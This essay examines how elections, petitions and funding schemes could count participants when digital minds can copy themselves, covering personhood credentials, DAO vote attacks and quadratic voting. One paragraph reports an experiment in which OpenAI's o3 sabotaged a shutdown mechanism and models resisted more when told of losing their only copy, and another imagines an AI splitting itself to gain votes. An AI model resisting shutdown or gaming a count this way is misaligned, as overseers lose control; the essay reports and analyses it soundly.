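Running copies more slowly could also produce more votes from the same hardware. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that running an em twice as fast would take nearly twice the hardware, at least initially. If costs also fall in proportion at low speeds, ten ems running at a tenth of human speed would have ten votes but cost about as much as one em running at human speed, apart from the extra memory.

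Weighting votes by speed would remove this advantage. A LessWrong contributor suggested it for a different reason, which was that an em running ten times as fast as a human would experience a four-year government as lasting 40 years. Another contributor replied that rich people could buy speed. As long as the cost of running an em stays proportional to its speed, weighting votes by speed amounts to weighting them by hardware.

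### One vote for a line of copies

Copies could instead share the vote of the person they came from, which Shulman and Bostrom suggest as one possible rule if humans could duplicate themselves. A LessWrong contributor explained that total voting power would then stay the same, so election results would change only when somebody changed their mind. In the 60–40 electorate, the supporters would still have 40 votes whether they made 21 copies or 21 million.

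Bostrom and Shulman also give some reason to think sharing a vote is fair. The law holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, even if they have changed a great deal since. Two recent copies can be much more alike than a person and their younger self, so it may make sense for them to share some rights and responsibilities. The argument weakens as the copies diverge. After fifty years apart, one copy may have little in common with the others but still have only a fraction of a vote because of a decision its ancestor made.

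The rule must also specify whose vote shrinks when someone makes a copy. Suppose Ann copies herself once, so that she and the copy, Beth, have half a vote each, and Beth then makes 98 more copies. If making a copy splits only the maker's vote, Ann keeps her half, and Beth's group of 99 shares the other half. If the vote is instead divided equally among Ann and all the copies, Ann has one hundredth of a vote, and Beth's group has the rest. Equal sharing therefore gives Ann and her copies a reason to compete with one another by making more copies.

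A faction could also get around the rule by creating minds that are not copies of anyone, perhaps by blending two people or training a new mind from scratch. If these minds get full votes, factions will make them instead of copies, but if they get none, the electorate will forever consist of the people who had votes when the rule began, their copies and new human children. An em might also live for centuries and keep its share of a vote, while a biological human's vote ends at death.

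Making all copies of a person share one vote could be extremely unfair in a society like Hanson's. One contributor notes that Hanson expects ems to be many copies of a small group of people. If a billion ems came from 1,000 originals, each vote would represent a million people on average.

### Making new copies wait

A waiting period would let copies develop their own opinions before they vote, much as children do for eighteen years. Its main advantage, according to a LessWrong contributor, is that it would stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards. Like the holding period for East India Company stock, it would force factions to plan ahead and pay for the copies' upkeep until they could vote.

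The cost of waiting for a copy to reach voting age depends on whether the law counts calendar time or the time the copy experiences. If the law required eighteen calendar years, a faction could run its copies at a hundredth of human speed, so that each reached voting age after about 66 days of experience and at a hundredth of the cost. If the law counted experienced time, a copy running a thousand times faster than a human would qualify in under a week. Officials would have to require eighteen years of both. If running a copy at human speed cost $1,000 a year, each vote would then cost about $18,000, unless the copy worked to cover that cost.

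Making copies wait to vote does not guarantee that they will come to disagree, because their creators can design them not to change. It also delays new votes without limiting their number, since a million copies made today would all reach voting age on the same day.

If copies had to wait eighteen years to vote, a copy of a 50-year-old could not vote until then, even though it would remember decades of voting and be as competent as the original. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to replace "obsolete" minds frequently with newer ones that earn more on the same hardware. If most digital workers lived for only a few years, the wait would exclude nearly all of them.

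### Limits on copying

The law could restrict reproduction instead of voting. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas, or a bond large enough to meet the needs of each new person. A bond of $100,000 would raise the price of 21 copies to $2.1 million, but a rich faction could still pay. Quotas would have to be very strict. If everyone may make just one copy, the 40 supporters can become 80 and outvote 60 opponents who make none.

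These limits restrict people who want copies for nonpolitical reasons. On LessWrong, one contributor called a world without self-copying hell, while another thought unrestricted copying would end in an apocalypse. Enforcement would also be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman say society would need to govern any hardware that could house a digital mind, including private computers. They suggest a digital inspector that reports any crimes and then discards its memory of the search. Ordinary punishment might not deter a group whose members would sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, so the law might have to target their creators or the goal itself.

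Illegal copies are an especially hard case, because letting them vote gives the faction that broke the law what it wanted, while barring them takes votes from innocent people because of somebody else's crime. Bostrom and Shulman would allow the law to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even though they have the same moral status as similar minds created legally. A LessWrong contributor proposed transferring the creator's rights to the illegal copy, so that the offender would lose everything. Others replied that a brain emulation has no reason to care whether the original or the copy keeps the rights, and that 100 copies sharing one person's income might each have too little to survive on.

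That last problem does not apply to votes, because having only a hundredth of a vote does not threaten anyone's survival. The least bad arrangement may therefore be to let people make as many copies as they can support, but let each line's combined vote grow only as fast as the human electorate. If the electorate grew by 1 percent a year, a line that began with one vote would have about 1.2 after eighteen years, however many copies it contained. This would prevent anyone from winning an election by copying, though each member of a large line would still have less say than a human.

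### Votes weighted by difference

If the problem is that copies agree with one another, officials might give less weight to voters who resemble others. One way to write such a rule is to score the similarity of every pair of voters from 0 to 1 and divide each person's vote by the sum of their scores, including a score of 1 with themselves. A group of n voters who have similarity s to one another and none to anyone else would then have a total of

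n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

votes. This is the formula for the effective number of voices, with similarity in place of correlation. A thousand exact copies have one vote between them.

A faction could evade the rule by giving its copies different hobbies, favourite colours and other traits that have nothing to do with politics. If this cut the measured similarity from 1 to 0.01, the thousand copies would have 91 votes. Officials could measure political opinions instead, but that would penalise people for agreeing.

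The rule would also penalise ordinary humans in close-knit communities. If 60 members of a church have a similarity of 0.1 to one another, they have 8.7 votes in total. Their 40 opponents, with a similarity of 0.02 to one another, have 22.5 and win. A LessWrong contributor made a related objection to requiring copies to differ from their creators, arguing that if the government decides how new voters must differ so that they will vote differently, it might as well set the policy itself.

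Another contributor proposed replacing elections with a leader built from memories that every citizen donates. The builders would merge duplicate memories, so making copies would add no influence. But a faction could send its copies out to have different experiences, and somebody would have to decide which memories counted as duplicates.

### No vote for digital minds

Refusing votes to all digital minds would end the race, but it would exclude people with the same interests as voters. An em of a former citizen might remember every election since turning eighteen. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether such a rule would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They consider the defence that communities may favour their own members, but point out that this would not justify excluding digital minds who already work among humans as advisers or administrators.

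A government could also abuse the dividing line. If some people had replaced parts of their brains with electronics, the ruling party could define "digital" in a way that excluded groups that tended to vote against it from voting.

Shulman and Bostrom think protected privileges for humans would be easier to defend if digital minds endorsed them, and they consider designing minds that would. They distinguish this from engineering a child's preferences, because programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences and have no natural default to follow. But a designer who can make minds content without a vote can make them content with almost any treatment. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that engineered consent does not reliably protect a mind, and that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into a vast exploited underclass.

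Humans and digital minds could also have separate governments, each with its own elections. Digital minds then could not outvote humans, but they could still race to copy themselves to gain votes in their own elections.

### What would count as one voter?

Sharing, waiting and quotas all require officials to know where one digital mind ends and another begins. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a critical response on a forum, argues that Bostrom and Shulman adapt the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that its basic categories will not survive advanced AI. One of those categories may be the individual as a distinct unit that can be counted.

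An AI agent offers at least three possible units:

| Unit | What would have one vote | How to get more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every running instance of one model, together | Retrain the model slightly and register it as new |
| Running instance | Each instance, while it runs | Start more instances before polling day |
| Persistent character | A continuing set of memories, goals and habits | Invent more characters, or copy one and change its memories |

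Weights are the easiest to identify, but if each set of weights had one vote, millions of instances with different memories might have to share it. If each instance had a vote, some voters might exist for only a few minutes. A persistent character is closest to what people usually mean by a person, and it is the natural choice for ems. But Arbel and colleagues point out that an agent can gradually receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original remains, and it is unclear when it becomes somebody else.

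For legal liability, they count agents by shared goals so that punishment deters the right ones. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that always blames Anna. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna will not deter her, so the law must treat them as two agents. If both are happy whenever either succeeds, the law must punish them as one. Elections do not have to deter anyone, so this is not a reason to count voters who agree as one.

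Arbel and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models' self-interest extends to their copies. The evidence is weak because the warning may have prompted the models to imitate stories about machines that fear death.

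*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests measuring the total amount of computation as an alternative to counting individuals. This avoids having to say which processes belong to whom. But it would make a poor voting rule, because it would again give votes in proportion to hardware.

There may be no right number of conscious subjects to find. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that someone has together, such as tasting a cake while feeling the warmth of tea. They describe joining two brains one connection at a time until there is a single subject. It seems implausible that one tiny connection turns two subjects into one, so there are probably stages at which the number is neither exactly one nor exactly two.

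They apply the same reasoning to a case from their earlier *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, in which an AI system in orbit controls 200 robots, each with its own processor. The whole system might be one subject if its parts are densely connected, or 201 if they are sparsely connected. In between, the number could be indeterminate, and 101 would be no better an answer than 1 or 201.

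Many people find it impossible to imagine being an indeterminate number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that asking them to imagine this is contradictory, because they would have to imagine something that is not unified as one unified experience. Their argument assumes that consciousness depends on complex physical or functional structure that can change gradually. Integrated information theory is an exception because it always yields a whole number of subjects, though Schwitzgebel and Nelson find its sharp boundaries implausible.

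Elections can use a dividing line that doesn't exist in nature. People do not become competent on their eighteenth birthday, but the law can use that date because nobody can make it come sooner. The system in orbit, however, could loosen its connections before an election, register as 201 voters and reconnect afterwards. Officials could guard against this by using the lowest number of voters it counted as over several years, but they would need permission to monitor the connections within a voter's mind.

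## Can people prove they are one person without revealing who they are?

Human voters are easier to count than a cluster of connected robots, but officials can't see them over the internet, so they usually ask for a name and an identity document. This prevents most fake and duplicate entries. It also gives a petition's organisers a list of its supporters, which may deter people who disagree with their employer or government from signing.

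A personhood credential would let organisers reject duplicates without learning any names. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) require the issuer to give each person at most one credential. They also require that each service see a different pseudonym for that person, and that nobody be able to link the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and all the services pool their records.

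### From enrolment to a signature

Suppose Maya wants to sign a petition for a bus lane. She first enrols with an issuer, which checks that she has not enrolled before. Her phone chooses a secret, a random number too long to guess, and puts it through a hash function, which turns any input into a code of fixed length. In practice, nobody can work out the input from the code. The phone keeps the secret and sends only the code to the issuer, which adds it to a list of members.

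To sign the petition, the phone must show that it holds the secret behind one of the codes, without showing which one. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose a colour-blind friend doubts that a red ball and a green ball differ. The friend hides the balls, swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks whether they changed places. Someone who sees the colours always answers correctly, while someone who is guessing gets through 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. After those rounds, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Maya's proof uses different mathematics and takes only one message, but it also shows that she is on the list without showing where.

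The list can be very long. Semaphore's *Circuits* explains how one open-source system arranges the codes in a tree. The software hashes the codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string remains. To prove that a code is in the tree, the phone needs only the neighbouring string at each level, which is 20 strings for a million members and 30 for a billion.

So far, nothing stops Maya from signing again. The phone therefore also sends a tag, which cryptographers call a nullifier:

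tag = H(secret, scope).

H is a hash function, and the scope is a public label for an action each person may take only once, such as signing the bus lane petition. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the tag was computed correctly, so Maya can't make one up.

Suppose her tag for the bus lane petition is 7f3a (real tags are much longer). If she signs again, the same secret and scope produce 7f3a again, and the website rejects the second signature. If she then signs a petition against a new car park, the scope is different, so her tag is c19e. Anyone who compares the two petitions sees two unrelated strings and can't tell whether one person signed both. The issuer can't tell either, because it never had her secret.

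The secret has to be random. If the phone used a nine-digit identity number instead, anyone could compute the tags for all one billion possible numbers and find out who had signed.

IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, warns that a scope can be too broad or too narrow. If the website used one scope for all its petitions, Maya would have the same tag on each, and the site could build a profile of her opinions. If it added the date to the scope, she could sign the same petition every day. An older version of World ID, a personhood system that uses iris scans, built the scope from the app's identifier and the name of the action, according to Worldcoin's *protocol internals*.

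Replacing a lost phone creates another problem. If Maya gets a new secret with her new phone, her tags change, and she can sign everything again. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the issuer may struggle to enforce the limit if people can replace credentials too easily. IPTF describes a design that could help. The tag depends on a fixed identifier in the credential, and a committee helps compute the tag without seeing the identifier. A replacement credential with the same identifier would then produce the same tags.

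Even perfect cryptography doesn't make Maya fully anonymous. The website can still see her network address unless she hides it. If she is the only person to enrol one morning and a signature arrives a minute later, the issuer can guess whose it is.

### Making sure nobody enrols twice

All of this relies on the check at enrolment. If Maya enrols twice, she has two secrets and two tags for every petition, and nobody can later discover that they belong to the same person.

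Many governments keep registers of people, so an issuer can ask for a passport or tax number. The issuer can record that somebody has used that number without recording which credential they received. Many passports also contain a chip with digitally signed data, which is much harder to fake than a photograph of the document.

The European Union is preparing a system that could support such credentials. By law, every member state must offer people a free digital identity wallet, an app that stores official documents. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) explains that the identity data in the wallet must be unique within each member state. Someone entitled to wallets from two states might therefore still get two. The wallet alone also doesn't provide anonymity, because websites that receive the identity data directly can recognise the same person across sites.

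Porcelli proposes putting an issuer between the wallet and the websites. The issuer checks the wallet, then uses a blind signature to sign a limited number of tokens without seeing them. Maya's browser spends one token at each site, which learns only that a person obtained it. Within a given period, she could pass as at most k different visitors on any one site. A k of five might be acceptable if the site only wants to keep out large numbers of bots, but on a petition it would let 1,000 determined supporters count as 5,000. Porcelli considers a k of one ideal but says the technology for it is not ready.

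The wallets are behind schedule. Member states have until 24 December 2026 to provide them, but Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had done so. In early December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make people easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

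World ID does not need documents. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises, and the system looks for a match among the people already enrolled. The difficulty is that each newcomer could wrongly match any of them. Let f be the false match rate, the chance that the system mistakes two different people for one, and let N be the number of records. If the errors are independent, the chance that a newcomer wrongly matches at least one record is

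1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

If the false match rate is one in a billion and there are a billion records, the system would turn away about 63 percent of honest newcomers as duplicates. With 18 million records, about as many people as World has enrolled, the same rate would turn away 1.8 percent. To keep that share below 1 percent with a billion records, the false match rate would have to be about one in 100 billion.

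Requiring both eyes to match would reduce false matches. If each eye has a false match rate of one in a million and the errors are independent, both match by mistake only once in a trillion comparisons. But a cheat who enrols again then succeeds if the system fails to recognise either eye. If it fails 1 percent of the time for each eye, about 2 percent of repeat enrolments succeed. These rates are illustrative and leave out people who deliberately try to fool the scanner.

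World has grown much more slowly than it planned. By April 2026 it had verified nearly 18 million people, less than 2 percent of its goal of one billion, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026). The article suggests that people may be reluctant to hand over biometric data, and they also have to visit an Orb in person. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that World made its app available in more than 150 countries in October, but that its "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb visit.

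Regulators have also slowed the project. Kenya suspended enrolment in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered a temporary halt in 2024. Adler and colleagues note that governments later lifted some of the restrictions.

The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed "pseudonym parties", which need neither documents nor scans. Everyone in an area gathers in a hall at the same time, the organisers close the doors, and each person receives one credential on the way out. *Identity Amortization* (2026) describes these parties as a way to bind identities to people who are physically present. If all the halls close their doors at the same moment, nobody can collect two credentials. This meets Douceur's condition that members test everyone simultaneously, by checking people in person instead of testing their computers. But carers, shift workers and people who are ill may miss the party, and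 dishonest organisers could hand out extra credentials at their own hall.

Members can also vouch for newcomers, as in SybilGuard. Adler and colleagues consider vouching a good way to establish that someone exists but a poor way to show that they have enrolled only once. A person could join through coworkers under one name and through a choir under another. Vouching schemes also need some initial members whom everyone trusts, and pseudonym parties are one way to find them.

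The table gives enrolment figures for four schemes outside government. The World ID figure comes from InternetUA, and the figure for the cryptocurrency Ğ1 comes from *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025). The others come from Adler and colleagues.

| Scheme | How it checks uniqueness | People enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| World ID | Iris scan | Nearly 18 million (April 2026) |
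| Proof of Humanity | Video and vouching | About 17,000 (2022) |
| Idena | Tests that everyone takes at the same time | Several thousand (April 2022) |
| Ğ1 | Vouching | 2,590 (April 2020) |

Some of these figures are old, but World ID was already by far the largest in July 2024, when it announced six million sign-ups. Even now, a national petition that accepted only World ID would exclude nearly everyone in most countries.

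### The case for credentials

Adler and colleagues base their argument on the premise that AI systems cannot pass as people offline or break the best modern cryptography. As AI improves, it gets better at solving CAPTCHAs, faking video calls and producing a selfie with a driving licence, but none of this helps an agent appear in person at an enrolment office. Fees are a weak defence against anyone who profits from padding the count. Full identity checks collect more information than most websites need.

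Credentials would also make bans effective. A person banned from a forum would return with the same tag, so the forum could refuse them without knowing who they were. The tag resembles the free but irreplaceable name that Friedman and Resnick wanted for online communities. Adler and colleagues fear that if nobody builds a system that protects privacy, institutions flooded with AI-powered accounts will demand legal names.

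They favour several issuers, each of which gives a person one credential. People could then choose an issuer they trust, and no single issuer could exclude them from everything. This would work well against someone who runs thousands of fake accounts, because each person could still get only a handful of credentials.

Counts would be unreliable if people could use credentials from more than one issuer. Suppose 40 people support a proposal and 60 oppose it. If each supporter signs with credentials from two issuers and each opponent uses only one, the result is 80 to 60. The organisers could accept only one issuer, or require the issuers to check applicants against one another's records. Either solution would again concentrate much of the power that having several issuers was supposed to spread.

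Some of the researchers had a possible conflict of interest. Steven Adler and Zoë Hitzig worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company that led World ID's early development. They disclose this connection and do not endorse any particular system.

### Credentials for sale

A credential shows that its original holder is a person, but that person can let someone else use it. Porcelli mentions that "puppeteers" rented the keys of Idena's members. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the general point that the guarantees of systems such as World ID hold only if people cannot resell or share their credentials.

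Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates or regular checks that the original owner still has the credential, either of which would force buyers to keep paying. A limit on each service also helps, since a rented credential can sign each petition only once, though it can still sign every petition. Suppose someone rents 2,001 credentials at $20 a month each, or about $40,000 in total. Each false signature costs $20 if they pad one petition that month, but 50 cents if they pad 40, which is about twice the price of passing a US phone check. Credentials would therefore do more to deter someone with one cause than a business that pads petitions for many clients.

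Sellers could also cheat buyers by taking the money and then cancelling the credential. Easy cancellation makes stolen credentials less valuable too. However, anyone who cancels a credential needs a replacement, which brings back the problem of people who report a lost phone to sign twice.

### Coercion and proof of consent

An employer might order workers to sign a petition and demand evidence that they did. A polling booth protects voters from such pressure because they cannot prove afterwards how they voted. But if the website publishes its list of tags, workers can prove that they signed, because a worker's phone can compute the tag again and the employer can look for it in the list. Someone who buys signatures can use the same method to check that the sellers signed.

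The website could keep the tags private, but then outsiders could not check for duplicates. This may be acceptable for a petition, where many people sign openly, but it is a serious weakness in a secret ballot.

Anonymity also stops officials from writing to the supposed senders, as officials did in southern California and North Carolina. A credential makes it much harder to use a stranger's name, but if someone has stolen or rented one, officials have no address to write to.

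### People left out

Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document and some 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. A system that relies on government documents would exclude many of them, and refugees would have particular trouble getting or keeping a credential.

Excluding people who lack credentials is unfair, and it can also distort a count. Suppose 10,000 people are divided 5,200 to 4,800 in favour of a proposal. If 10 percent of the supporters but only 1 percent of the opponents lack credentials, the count is 4,680 to 4,752, and the proposal fails even though nobody cast a false vote.

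Adler and colleagues reply that issuers can use different methods, so someone without a passport might use a fingerprint or have friends vouch for them. They also suggest making credentials optional for basic services. That would keep the services open to people without one, but they acknowledge that readers might discount anything from those people. An official who reports separate totals for verified and unverified comments would probably give more attention to the verified total.

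### The issuer's power

An issuer decides who gets a credential, so a hostile government could refuse to give one to its critics. It could also add, for example, 10,000 codes that belong to nobody and use them to sign any petition 10,000 times. The cryptography would hide the fraud because nobody can look up the person behind a tag.

Outsiders could compare the number of members with the population, and would notice if a town with 1,000 adults had 1,100 members. But if only 300 of those adults had enrolled, the issuer could invent another 700 members without exceeding the number of adults. Electoral rolls are easier to check because they contain names and addresses.

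Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits, open-source software and shared governance by governments and other organisations. Auditors could visit a random sample of members, but only if the issuer had kept enough information to find them. Keeping less information better protects members from surveillance but makes it harder to prove that they exist.

### When an agent uses a person's credential

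People will also want to lend their credentials to AI agents that shop, write and negotiate for them. World already offers a tool called AgentKit, and in October 2026 it announced a package for banks that includes verification of AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that proof of personhood does not work for agents, because operators can duplicate an agent's abilities at almost no cost. These schemes therefore count the people behind the agents. Under Porcelli's proposal, a program may act for someone but must stay within that person's quota. If Maya runs a thousand copies of an agent with one credential, they all produce the same tag for a petition, so together they can sign it only once.

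Linking an agent to its owner's credential also makes the owner more accountable. Adler and colleagues suggest that if an agent causes harm and its owner does nothing, a website could suspend the owner's credential without knowing who the owner is. They expect well-meaning owners to link their agents voluntarily, which would make unlinked agents look suspicious.

But the credential doesn't show what the owner thinks. Suppose a company supplies AI assistants to 10,000 people, and the assistants comment on every new energy rule by default. An agency that checks credentials would find 10,000 real people, each commenting once. If the owners never agreed to the comments, the comments are still padding. If they agreed to "comments on energy" without seeing any, the case resembles the North Carolina pipeline campaign.

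An agency could require owners to confirm each comment with a fingerprint or face scan. This would make it harder to send comments without the owner there to approve them. But an owner who quickly approves 30 drafts may not have read any of them, let alone formed the opinions in them. Officials can't tell the difference from the tag, because it depends only on the owner's secret and the scope. Maya's tag would be the same whether she wrote her comment herself or her agent sent it while she slept.

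## What could institutions count instead of persons?

Where credentials are missing or unreliable, an institution could instead count something that copying doesn't multiply, such as money, or rely on something that volume doesn't change, such as the arguments people make. Each alternative lacks some of what counting persons provides: equal power, information, a sign of strong feeling, or a result the losers will accept.

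### Votes in proportion to money

Most companies give shareholders one vote per share. Someone with 100 shares has 100 votes whether they keep the shares in one account or a hundred, so splitting stock among friends, as East India Company shareholders did, would bring no extra votes.

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) use the per-share rule online. A DAO manages money or software through programs on a blockchain, and its members vote with tokens that anyone can buy anonymously. In many DAOs, these programs carry out winning proposals automatically.

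Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, lost $182 million this way on 17 April 2022. According to *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023), the attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a donation to Ukraine but contained hidden instructions to hand over the project's funds. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that, after the required 24-hour wait, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, which had to be repaid within the same blockchain transaction. The attacker used the loan to buy about 80 percent of the votes, then passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan, all in that transaction.

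In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys used slower methods on Compound, a lending service. They proposed putting 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment scheme they controlled. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) traced the winning side's tokens to 29 wallets, or blockchain accounts. The group had bought about 564,000 tokens over four months and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Without the borrowed tokens the proposal would have failed, because it passed by fewer than 49,000 votes.

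Spreading the tokens over 29 wallets brought no extra votes, but it may have helped hide the group's strength. Members of Compound's forum thought the group held about 325,000 tokens, less than half the true number. Two similar proposals had already failed, and fewer people opposed each new one. The group then cast 82 percent of the votes in favour within 34 minutes, shortly before voting closed, leaving opponents little time to respond.

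Pahari and colleagues examined 48 DAOs and found that 44 had no protection against last-minute voting. The other four extended the vote if it reached quorum late, or allowed only votes against a proposal on the last day. Seven had all three of Compound's weaknesses: newly bought tokens could vote, late votes could decide the result, and nobody could cancel a malicious proposal.

Cancellation stopped five of ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to win a vote. In each of the five, a trusted party vetoed the proposal or refused to carry it out. Compound's members appointed someone with a veto after the 2024 vote. But a veto brings back the central authority these organisations meant to do without, because whoever holds it can also block proposals that most members honestly support.

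Voting by stake gives people unequal power by design. It can still produce informed decisions, because owners lose money if they choose badly, but someone who borrows a stake and repays the loan right after voting doesn't have that reason to be careful. The rule makes sense for people who have pooled their savings, but it would be a poor way to decide how clean a city's air should be, since the people who breathe the worst air often have the least money.

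### Fees, deposits and puzzles

An institution could let everyone take part but charge for each voice. In the earlier example, 10,000 people divide 4,000 to 6,000, and a padder needs 2,001 extra voices. At $5 each, these cost $10,005, while the honest participants pay $50,000 between them. If the fee keeps away a fifth of the people on each side, the margin shrinks, and the padder needs only 1,601 voices and pays $8,005. The fee therefore undoes part of its own effect, and it mostly excludes people with little money.

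Blockchain votes provide some evidence that fees discourage people from voting. Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, holds a free advisory vote before a binding one in which voters pay transaction fees. Pahari and colleagues found that more people took part in the free votes, though the paid votes involved far more tokens. Large token holders may have ignored the advisory votes, so the fee is probably not the only cause of the difference.

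A refundable deposit is easier on honest people. Someone who could otherwise earn 5 percent interest loses about 42 cents by leaving $100 with an agency for a month. But someone padding the count also loses only about 42 cents on each false voice, unless the agency can identify the false voices and keep their deposits, which requires the identity checks that the deposit was supposed to replace. The same problem rules out charging more for each additional voice, because the agency would have to know which voices belong to the same person.

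Solving a computing puzzle takes time and electricity. A puzzle that keeps a 50-watt laptop busy for an hour uses about one cent of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Someone padding the count could solve 2,001 of them for about $20, plus the cost of the machines, while someone with an old phone might wait all day to submit one comment. Puzzles can discourage people from sending millions of messages, but they do little to protect a close vote.

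A fee preserves some evidence of how strongly people feel, since people who pay $5 to object presumably care more than people who won't. But $5 means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the evidence is reliable only among people with similar incomes.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is meant to let people show how much they care without letting the rich buy the result. A person who casts v votes on an issue pays v², in money or in credits that everyone receives equally. One vote costs $1, 10 votes cost $100 and 100 votes cost $10,000. Each additional vote costs $2 more than the one before, so people stop buying when the next vote is worth less to them than its price. Someone who cares ten times as much as a neighbour buys about ten times as many votes.

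The rule works only if each person has one identity. Someone who divides v votes equally among m identities pays

m × (v/m)² = v²/m.

Splitting 100 votes across ten identities cuts their total price from $10,000 to $1,000, and splitting them across a hundred cuts it to $100. Each vote then costs $1, as if the institution sold votes at a flat price.

Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, studied a version for DAOs, in which a wallet with w tokens has √w votes. Let c be the cost, in tokens, of filling a new wallet and voting from it. Each wallet then gives √w votes for a total outlay of w + c, and the votes per token are highest when w equals c. An attacker with A tokens can therefore get

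A / (2√c)

votes. If c is 0.01, someone with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes in one wallet, or 50,000 if they spread the tokens over half a million wallets. Doubling the cost of a wallet reduces the attacker's votes by only 29 percent.

Bennett and colleagues applied this formula to ten recent proposals from each of five DAOs to calculate the average amount an attacker would have had to spend to match all the votes cast.

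| DAO | One token, one vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 |

An honest Uniswap voter who kept $74,900 of tokens in one wallet would have had 0.38 percent of the votes needed. The rule, meant to weaken rich voters, weakens only those who don't cheat by splitting their tokens across wallets. Rules that discount large holdings more steeply make this attack even cheaper.

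The five DAOs give each token one vote, so the comparison assumes that voters would behave the same way under a different rule. Honest voters might instead turn out in larger numbers to oppose an attack, or split their tokens among several accounts. If everyone split their tokens, votes would again be proportional to wealth. The conclusion would change only if the attack became thousands of times more expensive.

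Checking identities doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) considers two verified voters with equal budgets who each care about a different project. If both split their budgets evenly between the projects, each project gets about 41 percent more votes (√2 times as many) than if each voter had backed only their own. An organised campaign could arrange such trades among thousands of real people.

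### Matching donations

Quadratic funding applies the same idea to donations. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, wanted to support things such as free software, which benefit many people who never pay for them. If donors give c₁, c₂ and so on, a project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²,

and a sponsor pays whatever the donors don't. One person who gives $100 brings the project $100. If 100 people give $1 each, it receives $10,000, because wide support suggests that many people benefit. But one person with 100 accounts can give the same $100 and also bring in $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. Buterin and colleagues assume that the organisers can identify every citizen.

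Gitcoin, a fundraising platform, tried the method without reliable identity checks. It has distributed more than $60 million through quadratic funding, according to The Block's *Ethereum public goods funding protocol Gitcoin winding down its software division*. Sponsors provide a fixed sum for each round, so any matching money that fake donors attract is taken from other projects. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* reports that in a 2022 round, staff and software flagged 16,073 of 44,886 donors as fake and excluded them from the matching. Gitcoin estimated that this kept $879,000 from being misdirected.

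Gitcoin also estimated, from a sample checked by hand, that only about 9,900 donors were fake. Even if the system caught all of them, it wrongly excluded around 6,000 genuine donors, more than one in six. Gitcoin still preferred this to strict verification, which it expected to exclude even more people because they could not or would not complete the checks.

A better matching formula can't make identity irrelevant. *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, by Joel_m and umarkhaneth, who worked on Gitcoin's defences, gives a short proof. Suppose nobody can gain by splitting a donation between two accounts. The formula treats two donors, Alice and Bob, the same as one person who has split a donation, so they must get no more matching than one donor giving their combined total. Repeating this step with each additional donor shows that a crowd can get no more than a single donor giving the same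 total. A single donor gets no matching, so the crowd can't get any either.

Gitcoin therefore tried to make splitting less profitable. In the original formula, all the matching comes from pairs of donors. The 100 accounts that give $1 each form 9,900 ordered pairs, and each pair adds $1. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) replaces pairs of donors with pairs of groups, each made up of people who gave to the same project. Matching rises only when people from different groups support a project. If the 100 accounts have never given to anything else, they all belong to one group and attract no matching.

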